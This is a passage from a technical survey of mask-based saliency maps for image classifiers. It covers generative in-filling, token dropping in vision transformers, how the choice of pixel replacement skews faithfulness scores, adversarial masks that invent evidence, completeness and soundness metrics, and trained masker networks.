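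2. For each mask, let $G$ fill the hidden pixels, given the visible ones.
3. Run the classifier on the completed pictures and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the probabilities $\theta$ to lower the average loss.

For preservation, the problem in the notation used so far is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta,\; r \sim G}\Big[\, \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - \log \frac{P_c(\tilde{x})}{1 - P_c(\tilde{x})} \,\Big]$$

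The logarithm is the log-odds of the label, which in the toy example is the sum of the patches. A coin toss has no useful derivative, so the fourth step replaces it with a smooth approximation. The final $\theta$ is the saliency map, which takes 300 batches, or about a minute, to compute for one picture.

Using a random draw to keep or hide each pixel matters because a generator needs a clear distinction between visible and hidden pixels to fill in the hidden ones. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can keep 40% of a pixel, leaving it neither visible nor hidden. Chang and colleagues tried adding the generator to that older method by using a threshold to turn partial mask values into keep or hide, but the maps ranged from very diffuse to almost empty depending on the threshold.

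Chang and colleagues compared six replacements within FIDO. To score the maps, they cropped each picture to the box around its salient region and enlarged the crop. The score rewards small boxes whose contents the classifier still recognises, and lower is better. The test doesn't replace any pixels, so it doesn't favour the replacement used to make the map. The strongest generator scored −0.02, a weaker one 0.43 and a local average of visible pixels 0.54, while noise, blur and the average colour scored between 0.73 and 0.84. However, the strongest generator's maps agreed least with human-drawn boxes, with an error rate of 57.0% compared with 51.6% for blur. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps are meant to be small and can include useful surroundings. This is reasonable, because agreement with human-drawn boxes is weak evidence of faithfulness.

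A more serious objection is that the generator can put the hidden evidence back. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 pictures and found that the classifier kept much more of its confidence when the two generators filled the gaps than when blur, noise or average colour did. They count this in the generators' favour, because random gaps shouldn't remove the object. But it also means a generator can rebuild much of an object from what is left. If a classifier relies on a dog's left ear, and the generator redraws that ear whenever the right one is visible, hiding the left ear doesn't change the classifier's output, so the map leaves it out.

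A preservation mask can also select a region that the classifier ignores. Suppose the toy picture has a fourth patch, D, which shows a collar and adds 0 to the score. If the generator has learned that such collars usually appear with cats, it may draw A and B when only D is visible. The total is then at least 3, so D counts as a sufficient region even though the classifier ignores it. The formula above permits this because it combines what the classifier responds to with what tends to occur together in pictures.

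Agarwal and Nguyen took the generator that Chang and colleagues had used, showed it only the bird from each of 50 photographs, and let it fill in the background. It added feathers and beaks there. The generator had not been trained to complete a whole scene around an object. One of FIDO's maps for a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, marks parts of the net around the fish. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier uses the net, and it may well do so. But the net could also have helped the generator draw something fish-like, and the map is consistent with both explanations.

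For this reason Agarwal and Nguyen used the generator only to remove objects, where it fills the gap by continuing the visible background. They added it to three existing methods, and the resulting maps were similarly or more accurate on three common benchmarks and less sensitive to the methods' settings. In one of their examples of the problem with greying out pixels instead, covering part of a freight car lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39, but covering random pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003.

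Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can only be as good as the generator, and they expect the explanations to improve as generators do. Better generators should help with stray feathers but not with restored evidence, because they also reconstruct the hidden content more accurately.

### Leaving patches out

Vision transformers allow something much closer to removal. They represent each square of the picture as a patch token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, works on any number of them, so if a picture has 196 tokens, the network can run on 146 after the other 50 are deleted. Attention masking does much the same by keeping all the tokens but giving the hidden ones no weight when information passes to the others.

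Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 on images with blacked-out squares to a transformer of similar size with the tokens for the missing squares dropped. The transformer still labelled the flatworm a flatworm or, with other squares missing, a "sea slug". Across many images, it kept its original labels even with large parts missing, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. ResNet-50's new labels had little to do with the image once a quarter of it was black.

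They then tested how this affects explanations from LIME, the method behind the wolf and husky experiment. LIME hides many random combinations of pieces of the picture and works out how much each piece contributes. Across eight different fill colours for the hidden pieces, ResNet-50's explanations agreed with one another hardly better than random ones would. The transformer's explanations didn't vary, but only because its hidden pieces were dropped as tokens and not coloured in.

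Jain and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, in which they removed the pieces that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the network's own explanations did no better than random ones or explanations made for a different network. On the transformer, removing pieces according to its own explanations changed the predictions fastest, followed by explanations from a copy trained with a different random seed, while random explanations and ResNet-50's had little effect. So the black squares had hidden real differences between good and bad explanations. When the researchers trained both networks on pictures with half the squares missing, ResNet-50 improved greatly and the transformer barely changed, which suggests that the transformer could already handle missing tokens fairly well.

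*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further, claiming that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias at all. Its evidence is a handful of images that transformers still classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not, which is too little to support such a general claim. The remaining tokens carry their positions, so the network can still infer the shape of the removed region. Dropping tokens also removes only whole square patches, so it cannot directly reproduce the fine, partly transparent masks of most optimisation methods.

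The architecture is no protection if one blacks out the pixels anyway. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans. It correctly found a tumour in one scan, but blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer to "healthy" with the tumour still in plain view. This happened systematically. They measure the bias by comparing the share of predictions that each label gets before masking, $q_c$, with its share afterwards, $q'_c$:

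$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q'_c \ln \frac{q'_c}{q_c}$$

If a model labels complete scans "tumour" and "healthy" equally often, but labels 90% of masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.37. The measure does not detect errors that cancel out, so a model that swapped the two labels on every scan would score 0.

Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, corrects the network's output without changing the network. It multiplies the list of scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with both chosen so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete one. They found this competitive with retraining and with changes to the architecture, and it needs no access to the model's internals. However, the correction is trained to recover the original answer even from scans in which the masking has covered the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues judge the resulting explanations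 partly by whether the top-ranked features keep the original confidence, so some of the improvement may come from this training and not from a better ranking.

### How the replacement changes faithfulness scores

Researchers face the same choice when they test a finished map by hiding pixels in the order it ranks them. Poolpol and colleagues measured the effect of the replacement in a September 2026 breast MRI study, using seven saliency methods, four replacements and 116 test scans. They hid patches from most to least important in steps of 5% and averaged the model's confidence across all steps. This average is the deletion score, and lower is better. "Black" and "white" were values outside the scans' range, and "darkest" was the lowest value in each scan. The table compares a random order with three of the methods.

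| Order of removal | Black | Darkest | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The same maps of the same model are clearly better than random under attention masking, but not under black fill. The methods tested with black fill scored between 0.346 and 0.358, with HiResCAM slightly below the 0.355 of a random order. The model chooses among three diagnoses, and the scores are averages over the three. If black patches made it give the same output for every scan, the average would be one third whatever the order of removal. The scores under black fill are close to that, so a few black patches were probably enough to make the rest of the scan irrelevant.

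Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed-value replacement in general and recommend attention masking, but their results with simple fills are better than that suggests. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan also separates the best maps from random by a wide margin, so much of the trouble with black seems to come from how extreme the value was. The order of the top two methods changes with the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlap under all four replacements, so the study doesn't establish which is better. It also covers only one task and one model of modest accuracy. Even so, the results imply that a ranking of saliency methods means little unless it is reported with the replacement used and the score of a random map under that replacement.

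The choice of replacement can reverse a ranking on ordinary photographs. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, removed up to half of each picture, once starting with the highest-ranked pixels and once with the lowest-ranked. If the map is good, the classifier should lose accuracy quickly in the first case and keep it in the second. They compared filling with zeros, interpolating from neighbouring pixels, and a method of their own, which takes the hidden pixels from an adversarial copy of the picture, where small changes to the pixels mislead the classifier. The numbers are averages over three datasets and three networks, and higher is better in every column.

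| Map | Zeros: accuracy lost, highest first | Zeros: accuracy kept, lowest first | Adversarial: lost | Adversarial: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.226 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.724 | 0.808 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.542 | 0.672 | 0.721 |

When zeros replace the removed pixels, removing Grad-CAM's most important pixels does no more harm than removing random ones, and integrated gradients look best. When the least important pixels are removed first, Grad-CAM does best by a wide margin. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM marks compact areas, while integrated gradients and random maps mark scattered pixels, and scattered zeros harm the classifier wherever they fall. On ImageNet, the method rankings from the two removal orders correlated negatively for all three networks with zeros (−0.31 to −0.62), but positively with adversarial pixels (0.49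 to 0.61).

Interpolation did better still, at 0.76 to 0.82, although Hsieh and colleagues' method was the most consistent in 30 of 48 comparisons that included audio and brain recordings. They note that consistency alone doesn't show that a replacement is unbiased, since interpolation may be consistent because it leaves evidence behind. Their own replacement uses adversarial pixels, which look almost like the originals and hide very little. It measures how easily an attacker could mislead the classifier through a region, which is related to how much the classifier uses that region but isn't the same.

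The most recent results also depend on the replacement. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) explain VMamba, an image network that reads a picture as a sequence, by dividing the difference in score between the picture and a reference image among the pixels. They tested their maps on 1,000 pictures by removing pixels in both directions. With the average colour as the replacement, their method beat its closest rival on both versions of the network. With blur, the 95% interval for its lead on the smaller version fell from 0.22–0.35 to 0.00–0.12, and the two methods were equivalent on the larger version. Trędowicz and colleagues also used two replacements, an average colour and interpolation, to grade SEAMS.

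Kakati and Puhan's method does not optimise a mask, but its reference image acts as a replacement, and the maps depend heavily on it. Maps made with a black reference and with an average-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11. The score difference that the method divides among the pixels was almost the same in both cases (8.93 and 8.94), so nearly all of the disagreement is in how it was divided.

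## Masks that create evidence the image does not contain

The usual recipe for an adversarial example starts from a correctly classified picture $x$ and uses gradient descent to find a change $\Delta$, often too small to see, that lowers the probability of the right label:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; f_c(x + \Delta) + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Optimising a deletion mask is nearly the same problem, as *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out, because a masked image is also the original plus a change:

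$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r = x + (1-m) \odot (r - x)$$

A mask is more restricted than an attacker, mainly because it can only move a pixel towards its replacement, while an attacker can move it in any direction. With enough pixels, this restriction hardly matters. Suppose that fully replacing any one of a picture's 50,176 pixels changes the label's log-odds by 0.01, upwards for a random half of the pixels and downwards for the rest. Replacing the whole picture then leaves the log-odds unchanged. But a mask that moves each pixel in the downward half a tenth of the way to its replacement lowers the log-odds by 25, which takes a probability of 0.99 to practically zero. If each mask value has to cover a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the opposing effects within a block mostly cancel. The best mask of the same strength then lowers the log-odds by only about 2.5, and the probability stays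 at 0.89. Adversarial masks are therefore a much bigger problem at high resolution, and coarse grids help to prevent them.

Dabkowski and Gal show such a mask for a photograph of a tabby cat. Its changes are almost invisible, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the optimiser lowered the score for a cup by adding intricate swirls along its rim. In another, it left a pole intact and added sharp patterns to the sky. Anyone who read the second mask as a saliency map would conclude that the network relied on the sky.

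The position of the hidden pixels alone can also act as evidence, as when black squares led a classifier to label a flatworm a "crossword puzzle". The retrospective on I-GOS and iGOS++ describes the borders of grey and black fills as salient features for the network. Training does not prepare a classifier for such images. Brinner and Zarrieß cite earlier experiments in which networks confidently assigned labels to images that looked like random noise.

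### An explanation for every label from a black image

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the extent to which a mask can create evidence that is not in the image. They took a plain black image and, for each of 998 ImageNet labels, optimised a mask to make the network predict that label. They excluded only the labels that the network gave to the black image and to the fully masked image. The optimisation succeeded for all 998 labels on each of four standard networks.

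This was possible because the replacement was grey and the mask had a separate value for each colour channel. The optimiser could give every pixel any colour between black and grey, so it could use the mask to draw. It had 150,528 values to set for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and Wagner and colleagues had switched off the penalty on the mask's size. The test therefore measures what an unrestricted optimiser can do, but not how often ordinary, smoothed masks contain invented evidence.

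The same thing happened with photographs. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified with at least 99.5% confidence, Wagner and colleagues asked for an explanation of the least likely label, and the optimiser always produced one. With its mask applied, a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a "limousine" with a probability of 1. Few users would ask for that explanation, but the mask for the correct label was suspicious too. It kept far fewer pixels than a mask made with safeguards, and Wagner and colleagues assume that this was possible because the optimiser had added structure. Users would mistake such a mask for an unusually concise explanation.

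Their defence compares the network's inner workings on the two pictures. A neuron in a convolutional network computes one number, its activation, which is high when a certain feature is present at a certain place. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the original picture, the activation on the masked picture has to stay between zero and that value:

$$0 \le h_i(\tilde{x}) \le h_i(x) \;\text{ if } h_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad h_i(x) \le h_i(\tilde{x}) \le 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

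Wagner and colleagues wanted no neuron to respond more strongly to the masked image than to the original. For example, a wheel detector that did not respond to a photograph of a lizard should not respond to the masked version. Enforcing this strictly would have required building limits into the network, and the masks would then explain a different network, so they changed only the backward pass. If a neuron's activation was 2 on the original and is 2.3 on the masked image, the optimiser ignores the part of the derivative that runs through that neuron. If the activation on the masked image is 1.5, the optimiser uses that part as usual.

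With the defence, the optimiser produced the requested label from the black image for at most 0.1% of the labels. On photographs, the rate was 0.2% for one network and zero for the other three. The filtered optimiser therefore rarely finds such masks, but they may still exist because the forward pass still allows activations above the limit.

The defence also makes a smoothness penalty unnecessary, so the masks can pick out single pixels and colours. Masks for school buses mostly kept the yellow, while masks for minivans kept edges and often lost the colour. Wagner and colleagues tested whether the network relied on colour in the same way by swapping the colour channels of correctly classified pictures. On average, 83.3% of the 21 minivans kept their label after a swap, compared with 8.3% of the 42 school buses. In this case, the masks correctly showed that the network relied more on colour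 for school buses than for minivans.

More recent networks and methods have the same weakness. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised a nested series of masks to keep the label's score high at every mask size. Without further restrictions, this gave higher insertion scores than every other method they compared, on every network. But the maps were fragmented and noisy, and the same procedure could make a network predict a chosen label from an all-black image. This also happened with a vision transformer, so the problem isn't specific to convolutional networks.

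They also examined how the masked pictures achieved their scores. In a late layer, they switched off the channels that contributed most to the original prediction, one at a time, until the label's probability had halved. With those channels still off, the masks kept about 79 to 82% of their insertion score. The activations on the masked pictures had also moved far from those on the original, which suggests that the network arrived at the label in a different way, although the retained score alone could mean only that other channels also carry evidence from the original image.

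Their remedy, ClipGrad, refines the idea of Wagner and colleagues. It ignores a derivative only if following it would move an activation further from its original value, so the optimiser can still move the activation back towards that value. The strictest version applies this rule both above and below the original value, which lowers the insertion score somewhat. A looser version lowers the score less but follows the original computation less closely.

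### Counting edges that were not there

Another approach is to look for invented structure in the masked picture itself. In Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, an artefact is an artificial edge, and the hallucination score counts such edges:

$$\text{hallucination score} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the masked picture but not in the original}}{\text{edge pixels in the original}}$$

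If the original image has 1,000 edge pixels and the masked image has 200 edge pixels where the original has none, the score is 0.2. For a photograph of a barn, a pixel mask without smoothness constraints produced a barn outline that wasn't in the photograph. The label was correct, so the classifier's output would not have revealed the problem.

Smooth masks avoid new edges, but they can't separate fine details that lie close together, such as the strings of a harp and the child behind them. ShearletX, a method by Kolek and colleagues, therefore applies the mask to shearlets instead of pixels. A shearlet is a small, elongated ripple with a certain position, direction and scale, and any picture is a weighted sum of many shearlets. ShearletX multiplies each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1 and adds the shearlets up again. This can remove a pattern of fine lines from a region while keeping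 a larger shape in the same place.

They prove that multiplying the shearlet weights by numbers of at most 1 cannot create edges in an idealised picture with unlimited resolution. Where the picture has no edge in a given direction, the weights for that place and direction shrink very quickly towards zero as the shearlets get smaller. The multiplication cannot make them shrink more slowly, so no edge appears there. The theorem holds only approximately for real pictures, because they consist of pixels.

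Kolek and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet pictures. Unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores, and the smooth masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi scored almost zero. ShearletX scored slightly higher than the smooth masks, but kept more of the label's probability for the amount of image information it retained. It took 54 seconds per picture, compared with 12 for the smooth masks.

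The hallucination score is easy to compute, but it doesn't involve the classifier. It counts invented edges and leaves out invented colours, regardless of whether they affect the prediction. ShearletX can distort colours that don't matter for the prediction, and the theorem doesn't cover these distortions. The score also doesn't detect a misleading selection of edges that are in the picture.

### Completeness and soundness

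A mask can mislead even when all the visible pixels are real and the hidden ones add nothing. The three-patch classifier assigns a probability of 95% to its picture showing a cat. If we keep only C, the patch that adds $-1$, the classifier assigns "not cat" a probability of 0.73. By the usual standard for a preservation mask, C now counts as an explanation of why the picture does not show a cat.

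Wagner and colleagues' defence would allow this mask, because the neurons for A and B become inactive and the one for C responds as before. The strict version of ClipGrad would also allow it if the optimiser started with everything hidden, as Zhang and McMillan's does, because the optimiser would then reveal C and never reveal A or B.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, argue that such a procedure can't be trusted even when it explains the correct label. They borrow two terms from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove any false one. They treat the saliency map as a proof that the classifier labels picture $x$ as $c$, a statement whose degree of truth is the probability $f_c(x)$.

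To measure how convincing a map $m$ is, they keep its $s$ highest-ranked pixels, fill the rest with grey and read off the label's probability. They repeat this for every $s$ from one pixel to all $N$ and take the average, which is the insertion score:

$$g_c(m) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} f_c(\tilde{x}_s)$$

A method is $\alpha$-complete for a picture and label if $g_c(m) \ge \alpha f_c(x)$, and $\beta$-sound if $g_c(m) \le f_c(x)/\beta$. The corresponding scores run up to 1, which is best:

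$$\alpha_c = \min\left\{ \frac{\max(g_c, \varepsilon_1)}{f_c(x)},\, 1 \right\}, \qquad \beta_c = \min\left\{ \frac{\max(f_c(x), \varepsilon_2)}{g_c},\, 1 \right\}$$

The small numbers $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ stop labels with negligible probabilities from dominating the result. The method must produce a map for every label. Gupta and colleagues take the lowest $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ for each picture and average them over all pictures.

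In the toy example, the best map for "cat" ranks the patches A, B, C. As the patches are revealed in that order, the probability of "cat" is 0.88, 0.98 and 0.95, so the average is $g = 0.94$ and the completeness is $0.94/0.95 = 0.99$. The best map for "not cat" starts with C and gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05, which average 0.35. The classifier gives "not cat" a probability of 0.05 on the full image, so the soundness is only $0.05/0.35 = 0.14$. All these figures are computed from unrounded values and without the thresholds.

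In their ImageNet example, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They compared two versions of their own mask optimiser, with different weights on the total-variation penalty, with Phang, Park and Geras's trained masker from 2020.

| Method | Score for "desk" | Score for "desktop computer" | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
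| Penalty weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Trained masker | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The second method is the best if judged by completeness alone. But its mask for "desktop computer" makes the classifier more than twice as confident in that label as it was on the full picture, so its high score for "desk" is less impressive. The trained masker never raises the classifier's confidence in a label above its level on the full picture, but it fails to recover much of that confidence.

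More extreme cases come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures with ten labels. For a picture of a bird, the classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimised for "frog" raised the score to about 0.71, and the mask for "bird" scored only somewhat higher, at about 0.90. For a picture of a ship, a mask optimised for "cat" raised that label's score to 0.18. These masks were already optimised with a total-variation penalty, which encourages smoothness, so smoothness doesn't fully solve the problem. The 0.71 is an average over all numbers of visible pixels, so some of the masked pictures must have scored higher.

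The frog mask's soundness score depends on the threshold $\varepsilon_2$. It would be about 0.001 with $\varepsilon_2 = 0.001$, and 0.14 with $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, which Gupta and colleagues used for their CIFAR tests. No soundness score can fall below $\varepsilon_2$, so scores with different thresholds aren't comparable. In one CIFAR-10 test with a threshold of 0.1, masks without a smoothness penalty had an average soundness of 0.10, the lowest possible value, so for almost every picture the classifier accepted some wrong label with near certainty. The strongest penalty raised soundness only to 0.19 and lowered completeness from 0.99 to 0.80.

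The main comparison used 1,000 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The default method uses a preservation objective and fills the hidden pixels with random photographs from the training set, whereas the test fills them with grey. The method optimises a 56 by 56 mask, with a penalty weight of 0.01, and enlarges it fourfold.

| Map | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
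| Default | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Full resolution, no enlargement | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Weaker penalty (0.001) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Grey fill during optimisation | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *iGOS++* | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Trained masker (Phang, Park and Geras) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

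Optimising at full resolution raises completeness by 0.02 but lowers soundness by 0.26. Someone who looked only at insertion scores would choose the full-resolution version or the one with the weaker penalty, although both make it much easier to justify wrong labels. Coarse grids and smoothness penalties had been popular because they make masks look natural. Gupta and colleagues give another reason to use them: they make wrong labels harder to justify.

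They describe the loss in completeness as small, which fits this table better than their results on all of ImageNet. Those results used another network and counted only its two most likely labels. Smoothing and enlargement together raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 but lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71. Trędowicz and colleagues optimise at full resolution without a total-variation penalty, so these results are a reason to generate SEAMS masks for unlikely labels. Their random distortions and mixed replacement may compensate for the lack of smoothing and enlargement.

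Filling the hidden pixels with grey during optimisation lowers both scores, even though the test also uses grey. Gupta and colleagues think random photographs work better because the visible pixels then have to outweigh whatever the other photograph shows, which makes the task harder.

The last two rows show why these scores should be read with caution. A random map has a soundness of 0.69 because it is bad at justifying any label, right or wrong. Using the same central blob for every picture beats Fong and Vedaldi's method on both measures. (Gupta and colleagues used an adapted public version of that method, so its result may be slightly inaccurate.) The blob does well because photographers centre their subjects. When the researchers cropped each picture to a random corner, the blob's scores fell to 0.50 and 0.54, while the default method still reached 0.76 and 0.84.

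### Why contiguous masks help a linear classifier

Gupta and colleagues also prove that smoothness can improve soundness when there is no image at all, only a list of $d$ numbers. The classifier computes the sum of $w_i x_i$ and answers $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. A mask keeps a set $S$ of positions and sets the rest to zero, so it certifies the label $+1$ if

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i > 0$$

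and $-1$ if the sum is negative. When the classifier's answer is $+1$, some of the terms will usually still be negative, like patch C. A method that may choose any positions can collect those terms and certify $-1$. The theorem limits the method to intervals, that is, unbroken runs of positions, in a list that has first been shuffled at random.

Let $x$ and $w$ have length 1 with no unusually large entries, and let the full sum favour the correct label by at least $\gamma$. For any small chance of failure $\delta$, the theorem says:

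- An interval whose length is of the order of $\frac{1}{\gamma^2} \log \frac{1}{\delta}$ certifies the correct label with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- If the length is of the order of $\frac{1}{\gamma^2} \log \frac{d}{\delta}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, no interval of that length certifies the wrong label.

After shuffling, the terms in an interval of length $L$ are a random sample of all the terms, and the average over all the terms favours the correct label. The chance that a sample favours the wrong label falls exponentially with its size, roughly as $e^{-k\gamma^2 L}$ for some constant $k$. The extra $\log d$ arises because soundness requires that no interval favour the wrong label, whereas completeness requires only that one interval favour the correct label.

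Suppose a strip has 30 patches in random order, of which 20 add $+2$ to the score for "cat" and 10 add $-1$. A mask that can keep any ten patches can keep just the negative ones, giving a total of $-10$ and apparent evidence for "not cat". A run of ten neighbouring patches has a negative total only if at most three of them are positive, which has a probability of about 0.5%. There are 21 such runs, so the chance that at least one has a negative total is at most about 10%. For runs of five patches, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 81%, so requiring the patches to be neighbours helps only if the region is also large enough.

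The first part of the proof holds for any sufficiently long interval, even one chosen without looking at the input. This matters for saliency maps because such an interval confirms which label the classifier chose without showing which part of the input was important. The shuffling is also unrealistic for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. For example, a smooth mask can easily keep a zebra and hide the elephant next to it.

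### What soundness scores leave open

A method can get a high soundness score simply by returning the same map for every label. In the toy example, reusing the "cat" map for "not cat" raises the lowest soundness from 0.14 to 0.77 without changing the explanation of "cat". The trained masker of Phang, Park and Geras also reuses one map, so its soundness of 0.84 is less meaningful than the default method's score. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. To detect such reuse, they separately measured completeness for labels other than the predicted one that had a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one map score poorly on this measure.

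Soundness can also penalise a mask that isolates an object in the picture. Gupta and colleagues show pictures of elephants and zebras together, for which the classifier can be far more confident in one label than the other. Their optimiser produced separate, sensible masks for the two animals. If the classifier gives "zebra" a low probability because the elephant dominates, a mask that isolates the zebra will raise that probability and count as unsound. The formula scores it much like the frog mask, even though only the zebra mask reveals an animal that is in the picture. Gupta and colleagues leave pictures with several correct labels as an open problem, and recommend both scores as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to use.

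They also question the idea of an artefact, because a pattern that looks like one to a person may still matter to the network, and people can't tell by looking. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts reveal something about a network, but they want to describe its behaviour under normal conditions, where pictures like the cup with swirls on its rim almost never occur. The disagreement is partly about which pictures an explanation should cover. If an explanation is a rule that predicts the classifier's answers, the swirls belong in a rule for pictures that an attacker may have altered, but not in a rule for ordinary photographs.

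## Networks trained to produce masks, and answers hidden in the mask

Optimising a separate mask for each picture is slow, and the result may depend on quirks of that picture. A masker, a separate network trained to produce masks, needs only one pass per picture. It uses the same weights for many thousands of training pictures, so a pattern that misleads the classifier on only one of them does little to lower the masker's loss.

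### One masker for many pictures

Dabkowski and Gal trained their masker $g$ on an objective that combines preservation and deletion. Let $m = g(x, c)$ be its mask for picture $x$ and label $c$, let $\tilde{x}(m)$ be the picture that keeps the marked region, and let $\tilde{x}(1-m)$ be the picture that hides it. Training adjusts the masker's weights, and leaves the classifier's alone, to minimise

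$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\lambda_1 \operatorname{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\, \bar{m} - \log f_c(\tilde{x}(m)) + \lambda_3\, f_c(\tilde{x}(1-m))^{\lambda_4}\Big]$$

where $\operatorname{TV}$ is the total-variation penalty and $\bar{m}$ the average mask value. The exponent $\lambda_4$, which they set to 0.3 on ImageNet, keeps the deletion term from fading out too early. Cutting the label's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly changes the probability itself, but it lowers the 0.3th power from 0.25 to 0.06.

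Dabkowski and Gal's masker starts with a ResNet-50 that already recognises ImageNet's labels, and adds layers that turn its internal grids into a mask. After training on 250,000 pictures, it processed more than 100 per second. To evaluate the masks, they drew the tightest box around each one and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with the human-drawn box. The error rate was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks and 46.3% for a box that always covered the central half of the picture.

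Masks that match human-drawn boxes are plausible, but they may not show what the classifier uses, because parts of the training pull them towards objects regardless. The masker's built-in ResNet-50 is pretrained to recognise objects, even when the classifier under study is a different network. Dabkowski and Gal obtained good-looking maps on CIFAR-10 with a masker that started from random weights, so the masker doesn't need pretraining, but pretraining may still affect the masks on ImageNet.

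The training labels also influence the masks. At first the masker marked the dominant object whatever label it was given. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a wrong label 30% of the time and applied only the size penalty then, which makes an empty mask the best answer. This rule doesn't depend on the classifier's output, so if the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, training pushes the map for "cat" towards blank, even though something in the picture led the classifier to predict "cat". Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their masker may have biases of its own and leave them for later study.

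### Maps for any classifier, and masks from ten examples

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and rely on different pixels. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, give an extreme example, a dataset in which every picture consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right. They wanted a map that marks both, because it should show all the evidence that any classifier could use. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

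1. Adjust the classifier slightly, so that it gets better at labelling both complete pictures and pictures with the marked region hidden.
2. Add this version of the classifier to a pool of earlier versions.
3. Draw one version from the pool.
4. Adjust the masker so that hiding its region leaves that version as unsure as possible about the label, with a penalty on the mask's size.

The error rate for boxes was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same masker trained against one fixed classifier. Żołna and his co-authors also hid the marked regions and filled them in from the surrounding pixels. When the masks came from training against the fixed classifier, this filling-in greatly raised the accuracy of many other networks, so those masks had left much of the evidence in place. Training on many pictures therefore doesn't prevent artefacts by itself.

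However, using a fixed classifier doesn't fully explain the gap. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tuned an objective that rewards both preservation and deletion, and reached 39.7% with a fixed classifier and 35.8% with a changing pool. They also warn that a classifier-agnostic map may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. In the example with two copies, a faithful map for the classifier that uses the left copy would leave the right copy unmarked.

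Phang and colleagues' masker has only two convolutional layers, which read the classifier's internal grids, and the last two of the classifier's five blocks were enough. Maskers can also be trained on little data. With ten training pictures per label, the masker's error rate was 38.5%. Using all the pictures for the same number of training steps lowered this by only 0.7 percentage points, although the fully trained masker was 2.7 points better. Ten pictures for each of 1,000 labels also worked better than 125 pictures for each of 100 labels, even though the second set is larger.

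A masker also generalises to new labels. Żołna and colleagues trained both networks on half of ImageNet's labels and tested them on groups of labels from both halves. The error rate was 39.5 to 43.1% for groups that neither network was trained on, and 38.7 to 39.5% for the others.

Together, these results suggest that the masker mostly learns something common to pictures of very different things, such as how strongly the classifier's late layers respond where there is an object. The small number of examples is less surprising given that the masker reads the internal grids of a classifier already trained on all of ImageNet.

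The results also don't show that the classifier uses the same kind of evidence for every label. Suppose it recognises 999 labels by the object and polar bears by the snow. A masker that always outlines the object would be wrong on about one picture in a thousand, which would barely affect its average loss. It would outline the bear as it does every other object, and a user would miss the classifier's reliance on snow, the exception they most need to find.

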